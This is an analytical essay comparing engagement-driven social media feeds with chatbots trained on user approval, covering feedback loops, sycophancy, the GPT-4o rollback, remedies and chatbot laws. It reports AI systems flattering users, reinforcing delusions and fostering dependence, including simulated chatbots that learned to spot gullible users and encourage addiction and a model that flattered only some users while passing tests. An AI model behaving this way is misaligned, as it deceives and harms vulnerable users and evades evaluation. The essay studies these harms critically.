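Memory can carry the loop from one conversation into the next. If a chatbot has stored a note that the user's neighbours are watching them, the next chat starts from that suspicion. Experiments have found that such notes often make models more agreeable, but nobody has followed real users of chatbots with memory for months to see whether their beliefs harden.

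A chatbot's retraining loop is slower than a feed's. Users approve of certain answers, the company trains the next version to give more of them, and users then rate that version. People tend to like information that confirms what they already think, so training on their ratings passes this bias on to the model. Unlike a feed's loop, this one can harm people who never rated anything.

Sharma and colleagues found a trend consistent with a retraining loop. Among Claude conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The rise could also have occurred because different people started leaving ratings or because users came to trust AI more, and the researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

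Feedback loops of some kind almost certainly carry over, since every chatbot adapts to the conversation. How much these loops change real people is as uncertain for chatbots as for feeds. Only the retraining loop depends on approval signals, and the evidence for it so far comes mainly from simulations.

### Training and judging with the same signal

Companies use watch time and visits to help train feeds and decide which changes to keep. Facebook found that people opened the app less often when a model hid harmful posts, so it weakened the model. OpenAI similarly trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then let favourable ratings outweigh its expert testers' doubts.

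Meta's heart predictor can also do both jobs. Han and colleagues suggest using it to block any new version that would earn fewer hearts, but only alongside separate checks on things like safety and factual accuracy. Even with those checks, the rule could block a good version. The predictor gives low scores to proper refusals, so a chatbot that became better at refusing dangerous requests might fail the hearts test.

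Chatbot developers, like feed companies, can end up judging a system by the same user reactions that trained it, but they can avoid this by judging the chatbot another way.

### A chatbot writes its answers

A feed can show only what somebody has uploaded, but it has so much to choose from that Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who can engineer crisps to keep guests eating. A chatbot goes further because it can write something new for the user. No video explained why a corporate recruiter in Toronto had supposedly found a formula that would break the internet, but ChatGPT could write that explanation and then answer his questions about it.

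Chatbots add to the danger by writing fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, because people are used to treating a speaker's confidence as some evidence of knowledge. Dohnány and colleagues add that users tend to underestimate how much a chatbot flatters them.

A chatbot writes its replies instead of choosing from existing content, which makes the failure worse but also easier to fix. If every available video about despair is bleak, a recommender can only show a bleak one or change the subject. A chatbot can write a kind and truthful reply to almost any message, and its developer can train or instruct it to do so.

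### Distress in words

Feeds rely mostly on behaviour, while people tell chatbots how they feel, which in principle removes much of the ambiguity. A psychology student might linger on a video about loneliness without being lonely, but there is less doubt about how a chatbot user feels when they write "I can't face tomorrow".

What users type helps only if the system uses it well. In Jamie and colleagues' TikTok experiment, searching for help did not keep harmful videos away. Skipping mental health videos reduced how many appeared, but about the same proportion of them were harmful.

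A chatbot can interpret a plea for help much better than a ranking formula, but some kinds of distress are hard to recognise. According to Dohnány and colleagues, safety filters catch open statements about suicide more easily than a belief that grows a little firmer with each message. They also suspect that the unusual speech of people in psychosis or mania is rare in the training data, so a chatbot may respond to it unpredictably.

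A chatbot could also use people's own accounts of their distress to exploit them. In simulations, chatbots that learned to encourage addiction in gullible users identified those users from text. Access to these accounts therefore makes the failure easier to fix if developers reward the right response to distress, and worse if they reward approval alone.

### One model for everyone

A TikTok feed adapts quickly to each user. In the experiment by Jamie and colleagues, all the accounts began with similar amounts of mental health material, but by the second day their feeds had diverged according to what each account watched. They cite other research in which a distinct filter bubble formed within the first 200 videos.

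A chatbot's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are usually the same for everyone and change only when the company releases a new version, so one person's conversation can't retrain the model within hours. But when training goes wrong, it affects every user, as it did with ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI was able to restore the old version in about a day. A company can't fix a feed that has gone wrong for one user this way, because there is no single bad version to withdraw.

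A chatbot still adapts to each user, because the conversation shapes its replies. Dohnány and colleagues note that safety tests often use short simulated chats, while some real conversations last for days and could produce behaviour the tests missed. Users can undo the adaptation by starting a new chat, unless the chatbot's memory carries over the old conversation. This is easier than skipping videos to clear a subject from a TikTok feed.

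Shared weights thus make the failure slower to develop and easier to reverse, but they spread it to more people.

### A few people's hearts

Every viewer produces watch time, but users of Meta's assistant gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies. A small group of enthusiasts can therefore have a large influence on training. Suppose everyone uses the assistant equally, but 2% of users give hearts to one reply in 40 and the rest to one in 2,000. The overall rate is about 0.1%, and the 2% supply half the hearts. If everyone watched equally, 2% of viewers would supply only 2% of the watch time.

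On balance, sparse feedback probably makes the failure worse, because people who feel that a chatbot is the only one who understands them seem likely to press the heart button more often than people who wanted a recipe. It could also protect some vulnerable users, since somebody who never presses a button doesn't teach the chatbot to give them more of the same. Chatbots no longer differ from feeds in this way when a company uses continued conversation or return visits, which it can record for everybody.

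### Other rewards

Feeds have some safeguards against flaws in their own signals. X's ranking formula, for example, lowers the score of a post that the user would probably report. Chatbot training has stronger safeguards, because some of its rewards don't depend on users' reactions. A program can check whether a calculation is right, and paid annotators can judge whether an answer is safe.

Meta's training combined hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and limited how far the chatbot could drift from its starting version. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, but safety tended to fall as hearts rose, so the safety reward had to counteract the reward for hearts.

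However, Meta applied the safety reward to deliberately provocative requests and the hearts reward to a separate set of messages from real users. A reply to someone describing a lonely evening may have earned credit for its predicted hearts without getting a safety score. The chatbot would then have had to apply what it had learned from refusing dangerous requests to a very different kind of conversation.

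Rewards other than user approval make the failure milder, and they are the best reason to expect a chatbot trained partly on approval to do better than a feed ranked by watch time. They help least in emotional conversations, where there is no correct answer to check a response against.

### Subscriptions and advertising

Social feeds make money from advertising, so they gain when people watch for longer. ChatGPT has recently moved some way toward this model. It launched ads in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information reports 83 countries, but its own figures, 63 in September plus 26 new ones, add up to 89.

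OpenAI's advertising revenue has grown quickly from a low base. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August. In December its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate had reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the higher rate may not last. OpenAI expected total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so advertising probably brings in less than a tenth of its revenue. Advertising makes up about 98% of Meta's revenue, according to a column published by Advisor Perspectives (2026).

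When OpenAI announced the ads, it said that its $20 and $200 monthly subscriptions would stay ad-free and that subscriptions remained its long-term priority (Fortune, 2026). Subscriptions weaken the incentive to prolong conversations, because each reply uses computing power and a subscriber who talks longer costs the company more without paying more. But the company still needs subscribers to renew, so it has a reason to care about attachment and return visits. Ads also give it a reason to care about time spent, at least for people who don't pay.

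OpenAI has promised that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it will not optimise for time spent. The first promise has some technical support, because a separate system chooses the ads, although it reads the conversation to do so, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). This separation may stop the chatbot from recommending an advertiser's product, but OpenAI could still prefer a chatbot that people find hard to stop using, since longer conversations would bring in more money even if the two systems never interacted. OpenAI also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to deal with consumers inside ChatGPT, which could make the separation harder to maintain.

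According to the Advisor Perspectives column, the promise about time spent is the harder one to keep. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is sceptical of such assurances in general, citing reporting that Facebook kept accepting ads it knew were harming young users' mental health. These arguments are based on what social media companies did and don't show that OpenAI has broken either promise.

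OpenAI's early evidence about its ads is a little like watch time. In March, OpenAI (2026) reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people seldom dismissed them. But a user who leaves an ad on the screen may find it useful or may not have noticed it.

Advertising makes the failure more likely, but the failure can happen without it. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update more than nine months before ChatGPT carried any ads. Kleinberg et al. make the same point with an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks a kitchen according to what its owner eats. The manufacturer sells the pantry like any other appliance and profits only if the owner stays happy with it. The pantry still stocks large bags of Doritos because the owner eats them.

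### The features side by side

| Feature | In a feed | In a chatbot | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous behaviour | People linger out of interest or distress | People reply or approve for many reasons | Carries over |
| Early signal | Watch time comes before any harm | Approval often comes before the user acts on the answer | Carries over |
| Misleading averages | A few distressed viewers hardly affect the totals | A few vulnerable users hardly affect the ratings | Carries over, possibly worse |
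| Output that changes the user | More bleak videos may lower mood | Loops run through conversation, memory and retraining | Probably carries over, but the size of the effect is unknown |
| Same signal for training and judging | Watch time and visits | Thumbs and hearts | Carries over, but avoidable |
| Source of the content | Other people's uploads | Text written for this user | Worse, but easier to fix |
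| Evidence of distress | Mostly behaviour | The user's own words | Easier to fix, or worse if training exploits it |
| Speed and reach | Adapts to one person within hours or days | Shared weights change over weeks or months | Slower and easier to reverse, but reaches everyone |
| Who supplies the signal | Every viewer | The few who press a button | Probably worse |
| Other rewards | Penalties for reports and blocks | Rewards for safety, accuracy and helpfulness | Milder |
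| Revenue | Advertising | Subscriptions and some advertising | Milder with subscriptions, worse with advertising |

### How the comparison can mislead

The argument against the comparison is that feeds and chatbots do harm in different ways. TikTok's harm came mainly from quantity, since most of the videos on Chase Nasca's feed broke no rule and the danger was in seeing so many of them. A chatbot that discourages a teenager from confiding in his family does harm even if it happens only once. Spacing out similar videos is a sensible remedy for a feed, but spacing out such replies would not prevent the harm each one does.

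Users also have a different relationship with a chatbot than with a feed. Dohnány and colleagues argue that chatbots' companion-like behaviour and imitation of human traits set them apart from social media and partisan news. A feed may hold someone's attention for hours without seeming to care about them. If attachment causes most of the harm, research on watch time will not help much in explaining it.

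Chatbots are also harder to adjust. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights exaggerates when it calls their inner workings "infinitely more intricate" than the algorithms behind a "For You" page, but there is a real difference. Engineers who halve the weight on reshares in a feed can see how each post's score changes, but retraining a chatbot can have side effects in unrelated areas. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which training for empathy also made chatbots more likely to promote conspiracy theories and give incorrect information.

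Kleinberg et al., by contrast, expect their inversion problem to arise wherever developers train algorithms on human behaviour, and they apply it to software that imitates radiologists as well as to feeds. Dohnány and colleagues also support this part of the comparison, despite their view of companionship. They treat chatbot flattery as an ordinary case of proxy failure, like judging scholars by their citation counts.

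The two sides mostly answer different questions. The comparison with feeds helps explain how a company can reward the wrong answers and fail to notice. Someone using it would have expected users in OpenAI's live test to like the flattering update. But it explains little about how a bad answer affects the person who receives it, or about harms that didn't originate in users' approval. A company that studied only the history of feeds might stop training on thumbs ratings and heart reactions and consider the problem solved, even if its chatbot still played a doomed lover in role-play or its safeguards still failed after 300 messages.

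## Which remedies work for chatbots?

The remedies with measured results so far have someone other than the user judge the chatbot's answers. OpenAI reports much less flattery since GPT-4o, and far fewer poor replies to distressed people since it consulted clinicians. There is weaker evidence for collecting user approval differently or giving it less weight, and these remedies can fail the people who need protection. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had made ChatGPT safer, but its chief executive was also asking for more use of the kind of user signal that had caused these problems.

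### Asking people later

Companies that run video feeds tried surveys first. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and trains a model to predict the ratings that other viewers would have given. Facebook weakened its survey-based model when people opened the app less often. A survey changes a ranking only if the company will accept worse results on its older measures, such as how often people open the app.

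A chatbot could ask users a week later whether its advice had helped. That would catch advice they had come to regret, but not false beliefs they still held. It would also miss anyone who had stopped using the app, perhaps because the advice went badly. And a single rating for a week of conversation wouldn't show which of several hundred replies led to it.

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that it was changing its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction. Three months later, former technologists at US government agencies reviewed the company's response in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). They found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

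Retention is the long-term measure that every company already has. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users do what they came to do. But it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

Both usefulness and dependence bring people back, and a longer wait makes the two harder to tell apart because dependent users tend to stay while others often drift away from products they find useful. Suppose 550 people use a chatbot, 500 because it is useful and 50 because they can't stop. If 60% of the first group and 90% of the second are still using it a year later, 345 people remain, and the share who can't stop has risen from 9% to 13%.

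Retention also counts some successes as failures. A person who relied on a chatbot through a divorce and no longer needs it is recorded as a lost user. Asking people whether they use the chatbot more than they want to would help separate usefulness from dependence, though some would not admit it or would not know.

### Counting approval for less

The simplest way to limit the influence of approval is to give it a low weight in training. Meta's experiment with hearts shows the weakness of this remedy, since the assistant said goodbye nearly three times as often even at the lower weight. A low weight also reduces the signal's benefit as well as its harm, and it may still be too high for the few users who reward harmful answers.

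A stricter method counts approval only if an answer first passes a test of helpfulness. In the invented example of the weak business plan, the honest answer scored 0.80 on the primary signal and 0.40 on users' thumbs, while the flattering one scored 0.60 and 0.90. Suppose thumbs have 40% of the weight but count only for answers with a primary score of at least 0.70.

| Rule | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
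|---|---|---|
| Thumbs always count | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Thumbs count only above the threshold | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Same threshold, but the flattering answer's primary score has risen to 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

With the threshold, the honest answer easily beats a flattering one that would otherwise win. But the threshold depends entirely on the primary signal. If another change to the training raises the flattering answer's score on that signal above the threshold, thumbs count in full again. A threshold can therefore work well for months and then fail suddenly, even if neither it nor the weight on thumbs has changed.

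MiniMax already uses a basic version, discarding any signal attached to a reply that fails a quality check. That should remove broken replies, but a reply that is fluent, agreeable and wrong would probably pass. The filters Williams and colleagues tested failed partly for this reason.

### Leaving out conversations that show distress

A developer could also ignore approval whenever a conversation shows distress. This requires a way to detect distress, but false alarms do little harm. Suppose a company has 3 million rated conversations. If Claude's figure of about one in 300 applies, 10,000 of them show signs of severe vulnerability. A detector that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would discard about 150,000 ordinary ratings, which a company with that much data can spare.

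The 1,000 vulnerable conversations that the detector misses are a bigger problem, because a few hundred votes can be enough to change a model, as Hillel and colleagues found. A detector could catch nine in ten vulnerable users and still leave enough of their ratings in the training data to change the model.

A detector would also miss delusions more often than open despair, because delusions are harder to spot. It might well classify the Toronto recruiter's conversation about his formula as mathematics homework.

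Ignoring these ratings also creates a problem, because without any feedback about distressed people, a chatbot will treat them according to what it learned from everyone else, including how much people like agreement. The developer has to replace the missing feedback with another source of judgment, and OpenAI turned to clinicians. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped with an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. The company reports that the update produced 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards.

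As part of the same work, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its list of safety risks and trained the model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. Clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment. The addendum also introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance, so the company can at least compare one model with the next.

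Outside tests are valuable because OpenAI both set the standard and did the measuring. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental health crises. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory that tested it with Common Sense Media, praised its advice for particular conditions, such as an eating disorder, where a chatbot might once have offered only a crisis hotline. But the MIT researchers found that GPT-5 still faltered when people described feeling addicted to chatbots. Addiction is the problem that a company tracking how many users return each day has the least commercial reason to fix.

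### Testing for flattery before release

A sycophancy test gives a model a false claim or a poor plan, usually with a hint of what the user hopes to hear, and counts how often the model agrees. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives OpenAI's figures. In targeted tests, the rate of excessive agreement fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5. The company also found 69% fewer such cases among free users and 75% fewer among paying users.

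The drop in the targeted tests is at least 59%, so the two sets of figures roughly agree. Their agreement is more reassuring than either set alone, since a company can train a model to pass a test it knows about. It doesn't rule out a model that flatters only a few people, like the therapy model that passed public tests in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

Longer tests with simulated users are better suited to finding such a model. They can include the personal details and repeated pleas that might set off the bad behaviour, and they can show whether a model still misses harmful patterns in long conversations, as GPT-5 did. OpenAI's system card for two newer models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026), includes mental health tests in which simulated users behave adversarially. Such tests cover only the user weaknesses that their designers thought of.

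A company can also break down the results of a live test by group, but vulnerable users are so few that the test must be very large. Suppose a new version raises the rate of harmful replies in conversations with vulnerable users from 5% to 8%. With 30,000 conversations on each version, about 100 per version would be with vulnerable users, and the company would expect five harmful replies to them from the old version and eight from the new. A gap that small could easily arise by chance. With 300,000 conversations on each version, it would expect 50 and 80, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

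ChatGPT has more than enough traffic for the larger test. But running it means exposing 1,000 conversations with vulnerable users to the worse version, which is a good reason to try simulated users first. OpenAI must also count harmful replies rather than thumbs-ups, since some of the people harmed may approve of the replies that harmed them.

Tests miss problems that nobody thought to measure. In its second account of the April failure, OpenAI therefore promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to stop a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also planned to let interested users try some models early in an optional "alpha" phase.

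The veto is the better of these two ideas. People who volunteer to try a new ChatGPT probably like ChatGPT already, so an alpha phase could repeat the bias of the A/B test. Expert testers are at least there to find fault. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the veto works, because the public usually doesn't hear about launches that testers stop.

### What OpenAI did after the rollback

One remedy, having ChatGPT nudge people in very long sessions to take a break, was available before the flattering update. Safety researchers suggested it after the study with MIT found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Nothing came of the idea for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had fared.

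That objection was scientifically fair, but it was a weak reason not to add a reminder that users can dismiss. ChatGPT now has these reminders, which OpenAI presents as a way to keep use "intentional and balanced", but they don't change what the chatbot writes.

GPT-5 and the October update followed. In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could act as a friend again. Users could choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. It left a new council of outside experts to consider how erotica might affect wellbeing.

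Letting users choose a chatbot's personality allows OpenAI to offer warmth without imposing it on everyone, but the people most prone to attachment may choose the friendliest version.

Turley's "Code Orange", which set a target for daily users, came that same month. In December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues interpret this as a call to rely more on sources such as one-click feedback, the approach that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They write that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now have the benefits. A person who had worked on the model told them that the earlier gain in daily users had been "like a 'wow' bump".

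According to Gizmodo, Turley wrote that week that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to "feel even more intuitive and personal". In April, the company had also used the word "intuitive" to describe the personality it was aiming for.

None of this shows that OpenAI repeated its mistake. By then it had sycophancy tests, advice from clinicians and a benchmark for emotional reliance. User feedback also helps a model avoid real errors, and with those checks, using more of it is less dangerous than it was in April. But a target for daily users gives managers a reason to prefer the version that keeps people coming back, as they did when they chose HH. OpenAI has not published how much weight it gives to users' signals.

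As a last resort, the company withdrew GPT-4o altogether, more than nine months after it rolled back the April update. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by To Vima, that officials said in internal meetings that one reason was that the model's potential for harm was hard to contain. This suggests that replacing a model can be easier than correcting one. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, says most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it has collected involve GPT-4o, though that may partly reflect how many people used the model.

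Withdrawing a model can also hurt users who are attached to it. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt, and he called its removal "evil". Fortune reports that GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model at the time, had guardrails that discouraged the kind of relationship users had formed with GPT-4o.

Later versions have not satisfied every outside tester. In October 2026, Common Sense Media, which had helped test GPT-5 a year earlier, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the chatbot failed in five key areas. Both verdicts can be right, because a chatbot can be much safer than GPT-4o and still not be safe enough for a 14-year-old.

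### Writing the aim down

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The latest version, announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is based on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" wastes its abilities when people need them most. The model should consider how a user might respond after learning of a consequence they had overlooked. For example, a user may regret sending an angry email.

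This is close to what went wrong for the Claude users who regretted their messages. The Spec also addresses the complaint about paternalism. The model may raise such concerns and help the user reflect, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about hard cases. A hard case would be a person who enjoys a chatbot's company every night and says it does them good.

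A written aim can help only if it is used in training. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and the company released HH anyway. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the document as a framework for behaviour, and in another version of the post as partly a target to train toward and evaluate against. The company admits that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October version and says it is exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

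*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay by OpenAI staff, describes the goal as a default personality that is warm "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user". Staff can test a model against that goal, but it is harder to apply to a release decision, because a model that seeks no bond may still win an A/B test because of users who have formed one.

In its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why, Anthropic asks Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friendship improves their lives, not because they feel compelled to. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, but this aim doesn't automatically become part of every reward. The standard reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested scored Claude's answers about the same whether or not they put users at risk.

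Both documents mainly cover how a model should act. A company could train a model that follows either one closely and still choose its next release by how many users return.

### What the law reaches

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the first laws written for companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a child, its chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

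New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires companies to have a procedure for suicidal users, and it requires them to remind users of any age every three hours that they are not talking to a human. A company could train its chatbot on users' heart reactions, choose models by how many users return each day, and still comply with both laws.

The European Union's AI Act is broader. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers a system's effect as well as its purpose, so a regulator would not have to show that a company meant to exploit anyone. It could in principle apply to a chatbot that learned from approval to encourage a vulnerable person's delusion. But the regulator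 would have to show that the chatbot changed what the person did, which has proved hard in the American lawsuits. The Act doesn't specify which rewards developers may use.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. Of the remedies, these come closest to regulating the training itself. They would bar companies from making dependence a design goal and require separate consent from users before training models on their conversations. The first rule would be hard to enforce against a company that aimed only for high ratings and produced dependence as a side effect. The second would exclude the data of people who object, but users who regard a chatbot as their closest friend may be especially willing to consent.
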